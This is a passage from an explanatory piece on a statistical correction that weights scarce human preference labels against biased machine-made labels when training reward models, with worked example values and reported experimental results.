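If *S* = 0.2, the bias is 0.1 and there are 100 human labels, *a*\* is 0.83, so the human labels dominate. With 10 human labels, *a*\* falls to 0.33, and with 100 labels but a bias of only 0.01, it is 0.05. Earlier methods of this kind fixed *a* at 1, which removes the bias completely but leaves the noise from the *n* human labels, however many machine-made labels the developer adds.

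Unlike a confidence filter, which keeps confident errors, the correction counts them wherever they occur among the human-labelled examples. It acts on the average error, which matters most if Wilson and colleagues are right that scattered mistakes cancel out and mistakes that follow a rule do not. A preference for long answers is such a rule. A misconception about one historical figure probably won't appear among 100 labelled pairs, so the correction would miss it.

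Frankel and colleagues report that when human feedback was scarce, the method beat earlier semi-supervised methods at training reward models and in two ways of training language models on preferences or rewards. Their largest experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters. Because *B* and *S* aren't known in advance, the program estimates them during training from the same human labels, and the estimates are least reliable when labels are scarcest.
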